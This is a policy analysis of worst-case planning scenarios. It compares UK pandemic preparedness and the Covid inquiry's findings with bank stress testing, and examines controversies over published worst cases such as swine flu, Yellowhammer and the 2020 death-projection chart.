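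Ministers discussed the results in February 2017. They agreed that officials should plan for several kinds of pandemic, consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. The next month, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left all three items out of its work plan. The board worked on triage, social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft emergency law. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

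Health officials had discussed isolating large numbers of people at Exercise Alice in February 2016. The exercise imagined an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases, and officials discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone and completed neither of these two.

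The planning calculation did not cover mass testing. It started with the number of sick people and estimated hospital patients and deaths, so planners could use it to work out how many beds they would need, but not how many tests. Public Health England, UKHSA's predecessor, regarded testing a few hundred cases as "large scale". Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that the agency had never planned to test or trace contacts on a mass scale.

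The calculations also included only people with symptoms. By February 2020, according to the article *COVID*, officials were considering a worst case in which 80% of the population caught the new virus and only half of those infected had symptoms. The other half would need no hospital bed and take no sick leave, so they would not appear in the demand figures. If they could infect others, however, isolating the sick would miss much of the spread.

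No one had planned for the economic effects of trying to stop a pandemic, either. George Osborne, Chancellor of the Exchequer from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had not planned for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. The economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In April 2022, a new government board for pandemic planning noted that the national assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures.

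### The wrong disease, or the wrong aim?

Hallett found five flaws in how the government assessed risk. Three concern knock-on effects, the neglect of vulnerable people, and the weak connection between the assessment and what the country could do. The other two are easy to confuse because Covid-19 exposed both at once. Officials relied on too narrow a scenario, and they treated the deaths in it as something to cope with rather than prevent.

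Fixing one without the other would not have been enough. If the 2020 pandemic had been influenza, the government would have planned for the right disease and had some useful drugs, but its strategy would still have been to manage up to 837,500 deaths. If officials had instead planned for a coronavirus on the same scale but assumed that nothing could slow it, they would have planned for enough hospital beds and mortuary places but had no reason to build a mass testing system.

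Hancock told the inquiry that accepting the spread of the disease was a "significantly bigger" error than planning for influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months before the pandemic, so he was not a neutral witness. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that the government had failed to plan for prevention. Sir Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan for when everything else failed.

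John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, attributed the failure to the use of a largely unmitigated scenario. But such a scenario can be a good starting point for thinking about prevention, because it shows how much harm a successful measure would prevent. On the 2011 assumptions, each percentage point of the population that escapes illness means 670,000 fewer people sick, up to 26,800 fewer in hospital and 16,750 fewer deaths. Officials could have compared those reductions with the cost of testing or border checks, but they had no reason to do so as long as they assumed that the virus would spread whatever they did.

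Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for prevention. He repeated the point twice in 2014. The choice of disease was also open to challenge at the time. Hallett rejected several witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. In 2018, the World Health Organization put both diseases on its list of urgent research priorities, together with "disease X".

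She recommended that the UK's governments move away from "reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including what prevention could achieve. For pandemics, she suggested that a strategy should cover diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% of those infected, or more. If half of a population of 67 million caught the disease, between 3,350 and 3.35 million people would die, and no single set of restrictions would make sense at both ends of that range.

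### What carried over from influenza

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She argued that no government can plan for everything, so it should use good risk assessment to decide which capabilities to build and then adapt them quickly in an emergency. The Department of Health expressed the same idea in its slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hammond also said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken staff that her unit "did not realistically have".

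Early comparisons of the two diseases by the secretariat of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises ministers in emergencies, give this argument some support. On 10 February 2020, *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020) gave a death rate of 2.5% of cases for the influenza scenario and an estimated 1 to 3% for the new virus. By 3 March, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020) gave a worst case of 520,000 deaths for Covid-19, compared with 820,000 for influenza. A hospital or mortuary that was ready for the influenza scenario would have been ready for that many Covid patients or deaths.

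The same March comparison shows where the argument fails. For influenza, the secretariat listed antiviral drugs, antibiotics and a vaccine that would take at least six months to arrive, but for Covid-19 it listed no clinical countermeasures. Without drugs, the government had to reduce contact between people, which it had not planned for. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

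The influenza preparations were more useful for protective equipment. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, said the country never ran out nationally, although some places had shortages. According to *COVID*, officials also used lessons from Cygnus and related exercises in February 2020. The influenza work therefore helped officials deal with the consequences of Covid-19 but did little to help them slow it. South Korea, which had expanded its laboratory network and isolation facilities after MERS, found and isolated cases quickly from January 2020. It had learned from its own serious outbreak, but Exercise Alice had given British officials the chance to learn from that outbreak too.

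### How much has changed

In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) replied to the inquiry's findings. It agreed that planning should not rest on one reasonable worst case "in isolation", and said that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several scenarios. Such a requirement is weak evidence that practice has changed. The government also promised to make the additional scenarios more prominent and to state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly, but it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities".

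The UK Government's progress report *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025) announced a review of the NSRA's methods, to begin in late 2025. Officials had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial of the Academy's proposal to assess preparedness instead of likelihood.

Pandemic planning itself has changed more. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. In its implementation chapter, the government says that it wants to prepare for "different scenarios", but that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. The response plans are separate, and officials now organise them by how a disease spreads. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes the first, for respiratory diseases. Plans for diseases that spread by mouth, by blood or sex, by touch, and by insects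 and other carriers are due to follow. Planners who work through all five will have to consider measures that influenza never required.

The government has also started to rehearse containment. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Exercise Pegasus was to be the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Its three main days in September and October 2025 covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and mitigation once it had spread. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus therefore gave ministers a chance to practise decisions that might keep cases down. The Scottish Government's *Results from pandemic exercise Pegasus* describes the imaginary pathogen as a "novel infectious disease" and mentions a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for June 2026.

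Outsiders cannot yet judge how well they did, because the full Pegasus report is not due until winter 2026, more than a year after the containment phase. Hallett wanted governments to publish a report within three months of every exercise (Scottish Government, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026), but the UK government has allowed itself up to twelve months. Baroness Anderson, a government whip, told the House of Lords that interim findings had already gone into the draft strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

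The health security assessment that UKHSA published in June 2026 is the clearest move towards using several scenarios. Besides pandemic influenza, it includes a bird flu outbreak that the authorities bring under control after 2,000 human cases and 500 deaths, and a coronavirus pandemic with 100,000 deaths in the first year. The coronavirus scenario takes account of testing, restrictions and vaccination, rather than using the old assumption that nothing will slow the disease.

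The scenario is also oddly mild for a worst case. Recorded Covid-19 deaths in the UK passed 100,000 in January 2021, within a year of the first. The scenario has a vaccine ready for use after about three months, whereas the SAGE secretariat had expected to wait at least six months even for an influenza vaccine. Officials may have assumed that a countermeasure will work unusually fast, although they used to assume that none would work.

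UKHSA did not write a scenario for disease X. It expected a new disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, and it did not consider its method appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". The Cabinet Office disagreed and made disease X the pandemic scenario in the July 2026 register. This disagreement matters for frontier AI because the worst AI scenarios also have no precedent.

The disease X scenario uses much the same numbers as the old influenza one. The government's total of up to 840,000 deaths is the 837,500 from the 2011 calculation, rounded up, and the scenario is still unmitigated. A single severe benchmark is reasonable for planning hospital beds and mortuaries, but not for deciding whether to close schools or borders. For those decisions, ministers need to know how severe a disease must be to justify each measure. They cannot learn that from a scenario with 840,000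 deaths, because almost any measure looks worthwhile in it.

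## How bank stress tests use severe scenarios with a pass mark

The disease X scenario gives British officials a death toll to plan for, but it doesn't define how much preparation is enough. Bank regulators set a pass mark. They describe a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses, and check whether the bank would still have enough capital at its lowest point. This is a stress test, a calculation of whether an institution or plan survives a specified severe scenario. Some researchers now use the term for checking AI policies against imagined futures, but only the banking version has a long record of published passes and failures.

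### From a recession to a capital ratio

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. If a bank has lent £100, of which £92 came from depositors and £8 from shareholders, it can lose £5 on bad loans and still repay every depositor, but a £10 loss would leave it £2 short.

Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans at more of their value than safe ones. The main measure, the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, divides the bank's ordinary shares and retained profits by its risk-weighted assets. A test then runs as follows:

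1. The authority writes a path for output, unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates over several years.
2. The authority, the banks or both estimate the losses and income that would follow.
3. They recalculate each bank's capital ratio through the scenario and find its lowest point.
4. The authority compares the low point with a minimum.
5. A bank that falls short must raise capital, pay out less to shareholders or hold a larger buffer.

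Suppose a bank starts with capital of 14 on risk-weighted assets of 100, a capital ratio of 14%. In the scenario it loses 5 after counting its income, so it has 9 left. Its risk-weighted assets rise to 110, because borrowers in trouble count as riskier. The ratio is now 9/110, or about 8.2%. If the minimum is 7%, the bank needs capital of 7.7 and passes with 1.3 to spare. If the minimum is 9%, it needs 9.9 and is short by 0.9.

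### The latest British and American tests

The latest British scenario, in the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), begins with rising geopolitical tension and a 20% fall in world trade. Gas prices quadruple, inflation jumps, and the Bank raises its interest rate to 8% while the economy shrinks by 5%. The American scenario for 2026 is a severe global recession in which share prices fall by 58%, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test*.

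| | Bank of England, 2025 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 7 | 32 |
| Length of the scenario | 5 years | 9 quarters |
| Peak unemployment | 8.5% | 10% |
| Fall in house prices | 28% | 30% |
| CET1 ratio at the start | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| CET1 ratio at the low point | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Banks below their minimum | none | none |

No lender had to strengthen its capital after the British test, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). The news site London South East reported that at the low point, the seven banks together still had about £60 billion more capital than they needed to meet their minimums and the extra buffers for large banks.

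In the American test, the banks lost more than $708 billion, but their combined ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Michael Barr, one of its governors, equated one percentage point of the ratio with roughly $115 billion in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), so the losses alone would lower the ratio by about six points. Income probably accounts for most of the difference, since banks still collect interest and fees during a recession.

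The two authorities use the result differently. The Federal Reserve normally turns it into a requirement by formula. It takes the fall in a bank's ratio, adds a year of planned dividends, and applies a floor of 2.5 percentage points. A bank with a fall of 4 points and dividends worth 0.5 must hold 4.5 points on top of the basic 4.5% minimum, or 9% in all. If its ratio later drops below 9%, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. In Britain, supervisors use the result as one input when they set each bank's buffer, and the Bank of England says "there is not a mechanical link" between the two.

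A regulator can also stop stress test results from affecting capital requirements. The Federal Reserve announced before the 2026 results that they would not change requirements this year (Bloomberg Law, *Fed to Release Wall Street Bank Stress Test Results on June 24*, 2026), because it wanted public comments on its models first. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) because the decision left banks with buffers calculated from old data.

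### How regulators decide what is severe enough

The Bank of England calls its scenario "severe but plausible" and, like the Cabinet Office, says it is not a forecast. The Bank doesn't state a probability for the scenario. Its staff use judgement to design it, after looking at past recessions in rich countries and at what seems fragile in the economy now.

Bank regulators do follow one rule that civil planners lack: they make the scenario harsher when conditions are good. The American test has used a simple version, in which unemployment rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. In 2026 it therefore had to rise by nearly 5.5 points. If the real rate were already 9%, a rise of three points would satisfy the rule.

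Banks lend carelessly in booms, so they have more to lose when a boom ends. They can also build capital most easily while profits are high. A test that stayed just as harsh in a recession would push banks to hoard capital and refuse loans when businesses most needed them.

The same reasoning partly applies outside banking. In 2021 the Royal Geographical Society brought insurance specialists together with the officials reviewing the NSRA. One specialist, Raveem Ismail, described a "greed-fear cycle" in which insurers cut prices after quiet years and raise them after a disaster. Governments probably do something similar with emergency budgets. A rule that tightened the standard after quiet years would counter that habit, although a quiet decade doesn't make the next flood worse in the way that a long boom can make the next bank crisis worse.

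Severity also depends on the models that convert the recession into losses. The 1.6-point fall in 2026 was smaller than the 2.8-point fall in 2024, which was the largest in seven years, according to S&P Global (2026). The Asian Banker attributed the mild result to the scenario's interest rate assumptions, not to better loans. Barr calculated that new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of that increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

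The Bank of England also adjusted its test after a new accounting standard made banks record expected loan losses earlier. This would have made capital fall more sharply at the start of the scenario. The Bank did not want the change to raise capital requirements, so it delayed the worst of the recession, made some shocks slightly smaller and allowed for lower losses on consumer credit. This is defensible, since the accounting change doesn't alter what banks eventually lose. But someone comparing results across years can't easily tell whether banks have become safer or the test has become easier.

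### The insurers' line and the reverse test

Insurance regulation sets an explicit probability. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, and the British rules derived from them, an insurer must hold enough capital that the chance of its losses exceeding that capital within one year is no more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

An insurer might calculate this figure by simulating 10,000 possible versions of next year, each with its own storms, fires and market falls, and ranking them by total loss. The 50th worst marks the 1-in-200 level. If the loss in that year is £400 million, the insurer needs about £400 million of capital. The 49 worse years don't affect the capital requirement, whether their losses are £410 million or £4 billion.

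A yearly chance of 0.5% comes to about 2.5% over five years, which would score 3 on the British register's likelihood scale. A threshold at that level would give departments the common standard they lack, but the simulations behind it need data. Insurers have plenty of data on storms but rely on expert judgement for cyber attacks and terrorism. Participants in the Royal Geographical Society's discussion said that regulators require insurers to record, test and challenge that judgement.

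Insurers have also moved away from the single worst case that British planners still use. Emma Watkins of Lloyd's of London said that twenty years earlier the industry had focused on one "probable maximum loss". It now looks at losses across a range of probabilities, and adds scenarios for events it can't model well. Some of these scenarios change a key detail of a real event, such as the path of a storm, to estimate how much worse it might have been.

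An insurer can add up its exposure even when it can't estimate probabilities. If it covers 200 factories in one valley for £5 million each, it can't lose more than £1 billion there. Governments can't limit their losses by contract. The participants also admitted that scenarios can become "fossilised", with firms filling them in routinely long after the risk has changed.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. British regulators have required banks and insurers to run them since 2010. If risk-weighted assets rise to 110 at the bank with capital of 14 and a minimum of 7%, it needs capital of 7.7, so a loss of 6.3 would bring it down to the minimum. Its managers then look for events that might cause that loss, such as a deep fall in house prices, or a milder recession in the same year as a large fraud. They might also find that the bank could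 fail without such a loss, for instance if depositors withdrew their money faster than it could sell assets.

If any of these causes looks too likely, the managers are supposed to change the business. The method is attractive for hazards with no history because it doesn't require people to agree beforehand on what is plausible. But it can't rank the causes it finds, and it is unlikely to reveal any that the participants hadn't already thought of.

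### Banks that passed and then failed

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November, Ireland had to accept an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The Irish central bank then ran a much tougher test with outside consultants and found in March 2011 that four banks needed another €24 billion.

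The leniency was partly political. In 2010 European governments were not willing to plan openly for a default by one of them, so the supervisors counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading. They left out the much larger amounts that banks intended to keep until repayment.

A new authority ran the next test, in July 2011, using a stricter definition of capital. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, had a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. By October it was collapsing, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up. Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which its lenders stopped renewing. The test measured whether banks had enough capital and did not cover this risk.

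In July the European authority put the total shortfall at €2.5 billion. In December, after valuing government bonds at market prices and raising the standard to 9%, it put the shortfall at €115 billion. Most of that 46-fold increase must have come from the supervisors' changes to the test rather than from five months of bad business.

American tests have also missed some risks. The 2022 and 2023 scenarios had short-term interest rates near zero, as in earlier recessions. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have been little evidence that the bank was safe from this danger.

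The American test of 2009 has a much better reputation. During the financial crisis, officials examined 19 large firms and estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years. They published each firm's results in May. Ten firms needed a combined $75 billion in new capital and had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they couldn't. Nine met the deadline, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took more government money.

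*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), by Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines share prices around the announcement. Investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse, so the test gave the market new information. It is harder to show that the test ended the panic, because share prices had been recovering since March and the Federal Reserve was buying assets on a huge scale. The Treasury's promise probably mattered as much as the calculation, because it let officials report a large shortfall without starting a run on the bank. European supervisors had no common fund behind them in 2010, which gave them a reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

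### Should banks see the test in advance?

American banks have complained for years that the Federal Reserve sets their capital requirements with a secret model. Their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment every year before using them. The board adopted the plan by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, each bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two stress test results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

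Michelle Bowman, the board member in charge of supervision, argued that "regulated firms should be subject to clearly articulated and transparent rules" (quoted in regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025). Her argument is strong where the test result works like a law. A bank that must hold billions more in capital because of an equation has a fair claim to see it, and outsiders may find mistakes in it. Federal Reserve staff (2025) added that openness would give people confidence that the test was fair.

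Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, thinks banks will exploit the published model. Suppose it assumes losses of 4% on a certain kind of property loan, while a bank's own records point to 7%. The loan's interest rate reflects the higher risk, but the bank needs capital only for the lower figure. It therefore makes more of these loans, and its capital ratio in the test barely changes. Other banks do the same, until the whole system is heavily exposed to an asset whose risk the regulator has underestimated. Barr also expects banks to adjust their balance sheets to look safer on the test date, and to neglect their own risk models in favour of the official one, a result he calls a "model monoculture".

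He predicts that public comment will also weaken the test over time, because banks will object to every assumption that costs them money and stay silent about those that are too generous. And the Federal Reserve can't take back a model after publishing it.

In a 2019 notice, the Federal Reserve already acknowledged warnings that too much detail would let firms reverse-engineer the test, but it also thought disclosure could make the test more credible. Barr's alternative would tie capital less closely to each firm's result, leaving supervisors free to vary the scenarios, according to Banking Dive. The bank lobby rejected it as an abandonment of transparency. His alternative does target the source of the problem, which is that the test sets banks' capital. That gives banks both a reason to game the test and a right to see it. Nobody will know how much gaming there is until banks have worked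 under the new rules for some years.

### What civil risk registers lack

The National Risk Register has no pass mark. One obstacle to setting one is that a country has no equivalent of bank capital, which can absorb losses from mortgages and fraud alike. Spare hospital beds, for example, don't help when the water supply fails. A civil stress test would need a separate standard for each essential service, such as the maximum number of hours a town may go without drinking water.

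Financial regulators already use severe scenarios with a pass mark for failures that have little to do with capital. The Bank of England's cyber tests have examined whether firms could complete payments by the end of the day they were due. The Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that frontier AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat. It will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Regulators can use that scenario to test whether a bank would restore its payments in time without first settling how an AI system caused the damage.

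Some financial tests are closer to the register because they also have no pass mark. In June 2026 the Bank of England gave 46 volunteer firms a scenario in which shares fall by 35% and inflation reaches 7% (Lyon, 2026, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*). The Bank wants to learn how the firms would react and whether their reactions would make matters worse. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise of this kind, but the Bank has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

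The register also attaches no consequence to being unprepared. The ten American firms that fell short in 2009 had to raise a set amount by a deadline, and they had a lender of last resort. When Exercise Cygnus exposed gaps in Britain's pandemic plans, no body outside the government could compel ministers to close those gaps or set a deadline for doing so. The public did not see the Cygnus results at the time, whereas the American firms' shortfalls were on front pages the day officials announced them.

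Grades and penalties would also encourage public services to game the tests. A hospital that had to show 800 emergency beds might count trolleys, or beds with no nurses. Ministers could reduce this by publishing the standard, for example that water must be back within 48 hours, and keeping the details of each year's scenario, such as which pumping station fails, secret until the exercise begins.

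## What happens when a worst case is published

A planning assumption helps only the people who have seen it. Thousands of hospitals, councils and employers need it, so it usually becomes public, and journalists, politicians and worried families read it too. Critics call this alarmism, because governments end up frightening people with disasters that mostly don't happen. Britain had rows of this kind over swine flu in 2009, a no-deal Brexit in 2019 and the second wave of Covid-19 in 2020.

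### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

On 16 July 2009, when the new H1N1 influenza had killed 29 people in the UK, England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, told reporters that the NHS was planning for up to 65,000 deaths. *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* (Laurance, 2009) reports that Donaldson called this a reasonable worst-case scenario, not a prediction, and said it was too early to give "even ballpark figures" for the likely toll.

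The figure was the largest of six. Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, a post on the BBC's website, listed them all:

| Share of population ill | Deaths if 0.1% of the sick die | Deaths if 0.35% of the sick die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| 30% | 19,000 | 65,000 |

None of the six had a probability attached. Walsh thought 65,000 "extraordinarily high" given what was happening in other countries, and he correctly expected headline writers to choose it. He wrote that journalists who are given a range tend "to go for the extremes".

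The government lowered the worst case twice. The September version still assumed that 30% of people would fall ill, but CIR Magazine's *Nothing to sniff at* reported that it put the fatality rate at only 0.1%. Those rates give 19,000 deaths, a figure already in the July table. In October, the UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for planners* (2009) cut the share falling ill from 30% to 12%, peak staff absence from 12% to 5%, and worst-case deaths to "a further 1,000".

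Most of this 65-fold fall came from a lower fatality rate. If 12% of about 62 million people fall ill and 1,000 of them die, the rate is roughly 0.013%, which is 26 times lower than the 0.35% assumed in July. The share of people falling ill dropped by a factor of only 2.5. Scientists could count deaths in July, but many infected people had no symptoms and never appeared in the figures, so nobody knew how many infections to divide the deaths by.

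By March 2010, 457 people in the UK were known to have died of swine flu. October's worst case of 1,000 further deaths is a fairer comparison than the usual 65,000, because officials had decent data by then. About 320 of the 457 died after the end of October, roughly a third of that worst case.

Dame Deirdre Hine reviewed the pandemic response for the UK's four health ministers in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010). She judged it "proportionate and effective" overall, but was unhappy with how officials had calculated and presented the planning figures. They had combined pessimistic values for each parameter. Each value was a reasonable worst case on its own, but the combination was much less likely. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the illness rate is as bad as assumed, and an independent 10% chance that the fatality rate is, the chance of both is only 1%. Hine also thought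 the phrase "reasonable worst case" was misleading because it suggests something fairly likely. She asked health departments to reconsider it, but the government still uses it sixteen years later.

Hine's most useful finding was that officials released only the worst case, even though the government's modellers could forecast the second wave very accurately once the first had passed. People could see that the disease was mild, but they had no official estimate that matched what they saw. Hine recommended publishing best estimates regularly, partly because a figure that comes out every week makes less news.

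The worst case did help planners. In May 2009, the Home Office found that regions were making progress on plans for 55,000 deaths but had gaps in their plans for 210,000 or more. By August, every English and Welsh region had plans for 65,000 deaths.

### Yellowhammer: base case or worst case?

Operation Yellowhammer was the British government's programme to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. On 18 August 2019, the *Sunday Times* published leaked planning assumptions from it, which included disrupted medicine supplies, less fresh food and possible shortages of drinking water. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the preparations, said the papers described a worst case. Euronews (2019) pointed out that the papers used the phrase "base scenario".

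The dispute was less about the figures themselves than about whether they described a likely outcome or a worst case. The newspaper quoted a Cabinet Office source, cited in Irwin Mitchell's *Brexit and Operation Yellowhammer* (2019), who called them likely scenarios and "not the worst-case scenario". The leaked copy of the UK government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019) began with the heading "Base scenario". In September, Parliament forced the government to publish the document, and the published version was titled "Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions", although its opening assumptions were almost word for word the same.

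The UK government had a decent answer to what looked like a cover-up. Its *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) explained that "base scenario" referred to fixed starting points, such as the date of departure, on which officials built the worst case. The leaked heading did appear directly above assumptions of that kind. The factsheet also cited a March report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which said departments were working to a reasonable worst case. Ministers therefore can't have invented the description to limit the damage from the August leak.

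The evidence supports the government's account of what the document was meant to be. It gives weaker support to the government's view of how likely the events were, since somebody in the Cabinet Office apparently believed they would probably happen, and the document gave no probability that could settle the matter. Each political side read it in the way that suited it. Ministers stressed that the events were unlikely, while DW's *UK government publishes Brexit worst-case scenario* reports that Labour's Brexit spokesman, Keir Starmer, accused Boris Johnson of being dishonest about the consequences of leaving without a deal. Britain left with an agreement in January 2020, so nobody found out whether the events would have followed a no-deal exit.

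### The chart with 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Sir Patrick Vallance and Sir Christopher Whitty, the government's chief scientific and medical advisers, presented slides on television just before Johnson announced a second national lockdown. One chart showed possible daily deaths in England over the winter, with the highest curve passing 4,000. The caption in the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) read "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". Johnson then said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures".

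Four academic groups had drawn the curves between 9 and 19 October to help officials write a new reasonable worst case. The government's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, reported in *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) that the groups assumed each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others at the start and winter would raise transmission by about 10%. The groups left out the regional restrictions that began in mid-October. The committee warned that the height and timing of the peak were very sensitive to such assumptions.

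In *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, Howdon and Heneghan (2020) criticise the briefing and read off the daily deaths each curve implied for 1 November, when the actual average was just over 200. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* gives the peaks of the three lower curves.

| Modelling group | Deaths a day on 1 November | Deaths a day at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | over 4,000 |
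| Imperial College London | 486 | 2,700 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 | 2,000 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1,900 |

The top curve was already about five times too high on the day after the briefing. Infections that have already happened largely determine deaths over the next three weeks, so the missing regional restrictions can't explain the error. The BBC's article *COVID* reported that the group had produced a lower estimate before the briefing, but the presenters did not use it. Officials also had to correct a different chart, which projected deaths over the next six weeks. Its upper range fell from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*.

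However, the two lowest curves were close to the real figure on 1 November and still reached about 2,000 deaths a day. The presenters could have dropped the top curve and made nearly the same case. They also had stronger evidence. Whitty told MPs that the number of Covid patients in English hospitals had risen from 536 on 7 September to over 10,000 by 3 November. He said his advice did not depend much on long-range models. At the same hearing, recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), Vallance said the six-week projections were more reliable, and that the government's scientific advisers had no agreed view of what would happen beyond six weeks.

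The statistics regulator objected to a lack of openness. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* noted that officials had published the sources for the slides three days late, and that Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case when nobody outside government could see its data or assumptions. Humpherson (2020), the head of regulation, asked governments in a letter to Vallance, *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, to publish a model's results, methods and key assumptions at the moment they cite it. Hansard's *Covid-19* (2020) records Lord Lamont, a former Chancellor, telling the House of Lords that officials should never have shown the graph.

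The official worst case in force at the time was too mild, even as people argued over a draft that looked too frightening. It allowed for 12,000 to 13,000 infections a day in England throughout October. By the middle of the month, advisers estimated that there were 43,000 to 74,000 a day, according to City A.M.'s *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns*. The same scenario had a winter death rate of 800 a day, according to Reaction. On the UK's worst day, 19 January 2021, 1,490 people died despite two further lockdowns, according to the BBC. Definitions of a Covid death vary, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

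### How the condition gets lost

A planning figure has the form "if A happens, the harm could reasonably be as bad as B". For the Covid chart, A was no change in policy or behaviour. For Yellowhammer, it was a no-deal Brexit. In 2009 the pandemic had already arrived, so A was a set of pessimistic values for illness and death.

People who repeat a worst-case planning figure tend to drop the condition attached to it. In July 2009, Donaldson said explicitly that 65,000 deaths was not a prediction. By September, a BBC story preserved in News Sniffer's *Swine flu death estimate lowered* opened with "Predictions that 65,000 people could die". The following July, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* treated the warnings as a failed forecast, saying they had "proved far too pessimistic".

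Caveats did not stop people from treating worst cases as forecasts. Donaldson gave his caveat aloud, and the 2020 slide had one in capital letters. But headlines rarely have room for the assumptions behind a number, and readers remember the number anyway. The government also undermined its own caveat in 2020, when the prime minister presented worst-case curves as a reason to close shops. Viewers understandably took the curves as a forecast.

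Whitty told MPs that the projection was "not intended to happen", as Tom Goodenough reported in the *Spectator*. He had a point, since a warning that leads to action may prevent what it warns of. The curves assumed "no changes in policy or behaviour", which was no longer true once lockdown began on 5 November, so later deaths couldn't show whether the curves had been right. Deaths before the lockdown could still test them, so the comparison for 1 November is more damaging than any comparison with the January peak.

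### Can a worst case be wrong?

Even when the condition holds, a mild outcome is weak evidence against a worst case. Suppose officials choose a death toll that they think one pandemic in twenty would reach, and a critic thinks only one in a thousand would. If the next pandemic is mild and doesn't reach that toll, the officials gave that result a 95% chance and the critic gave it 99.9%, so it favours the critic by a ratio of only 1.05 to one. It would take about 60 mild pandemics in a row to favour the critic by twenty to one, but Britain has had six major pandemics since 1900.

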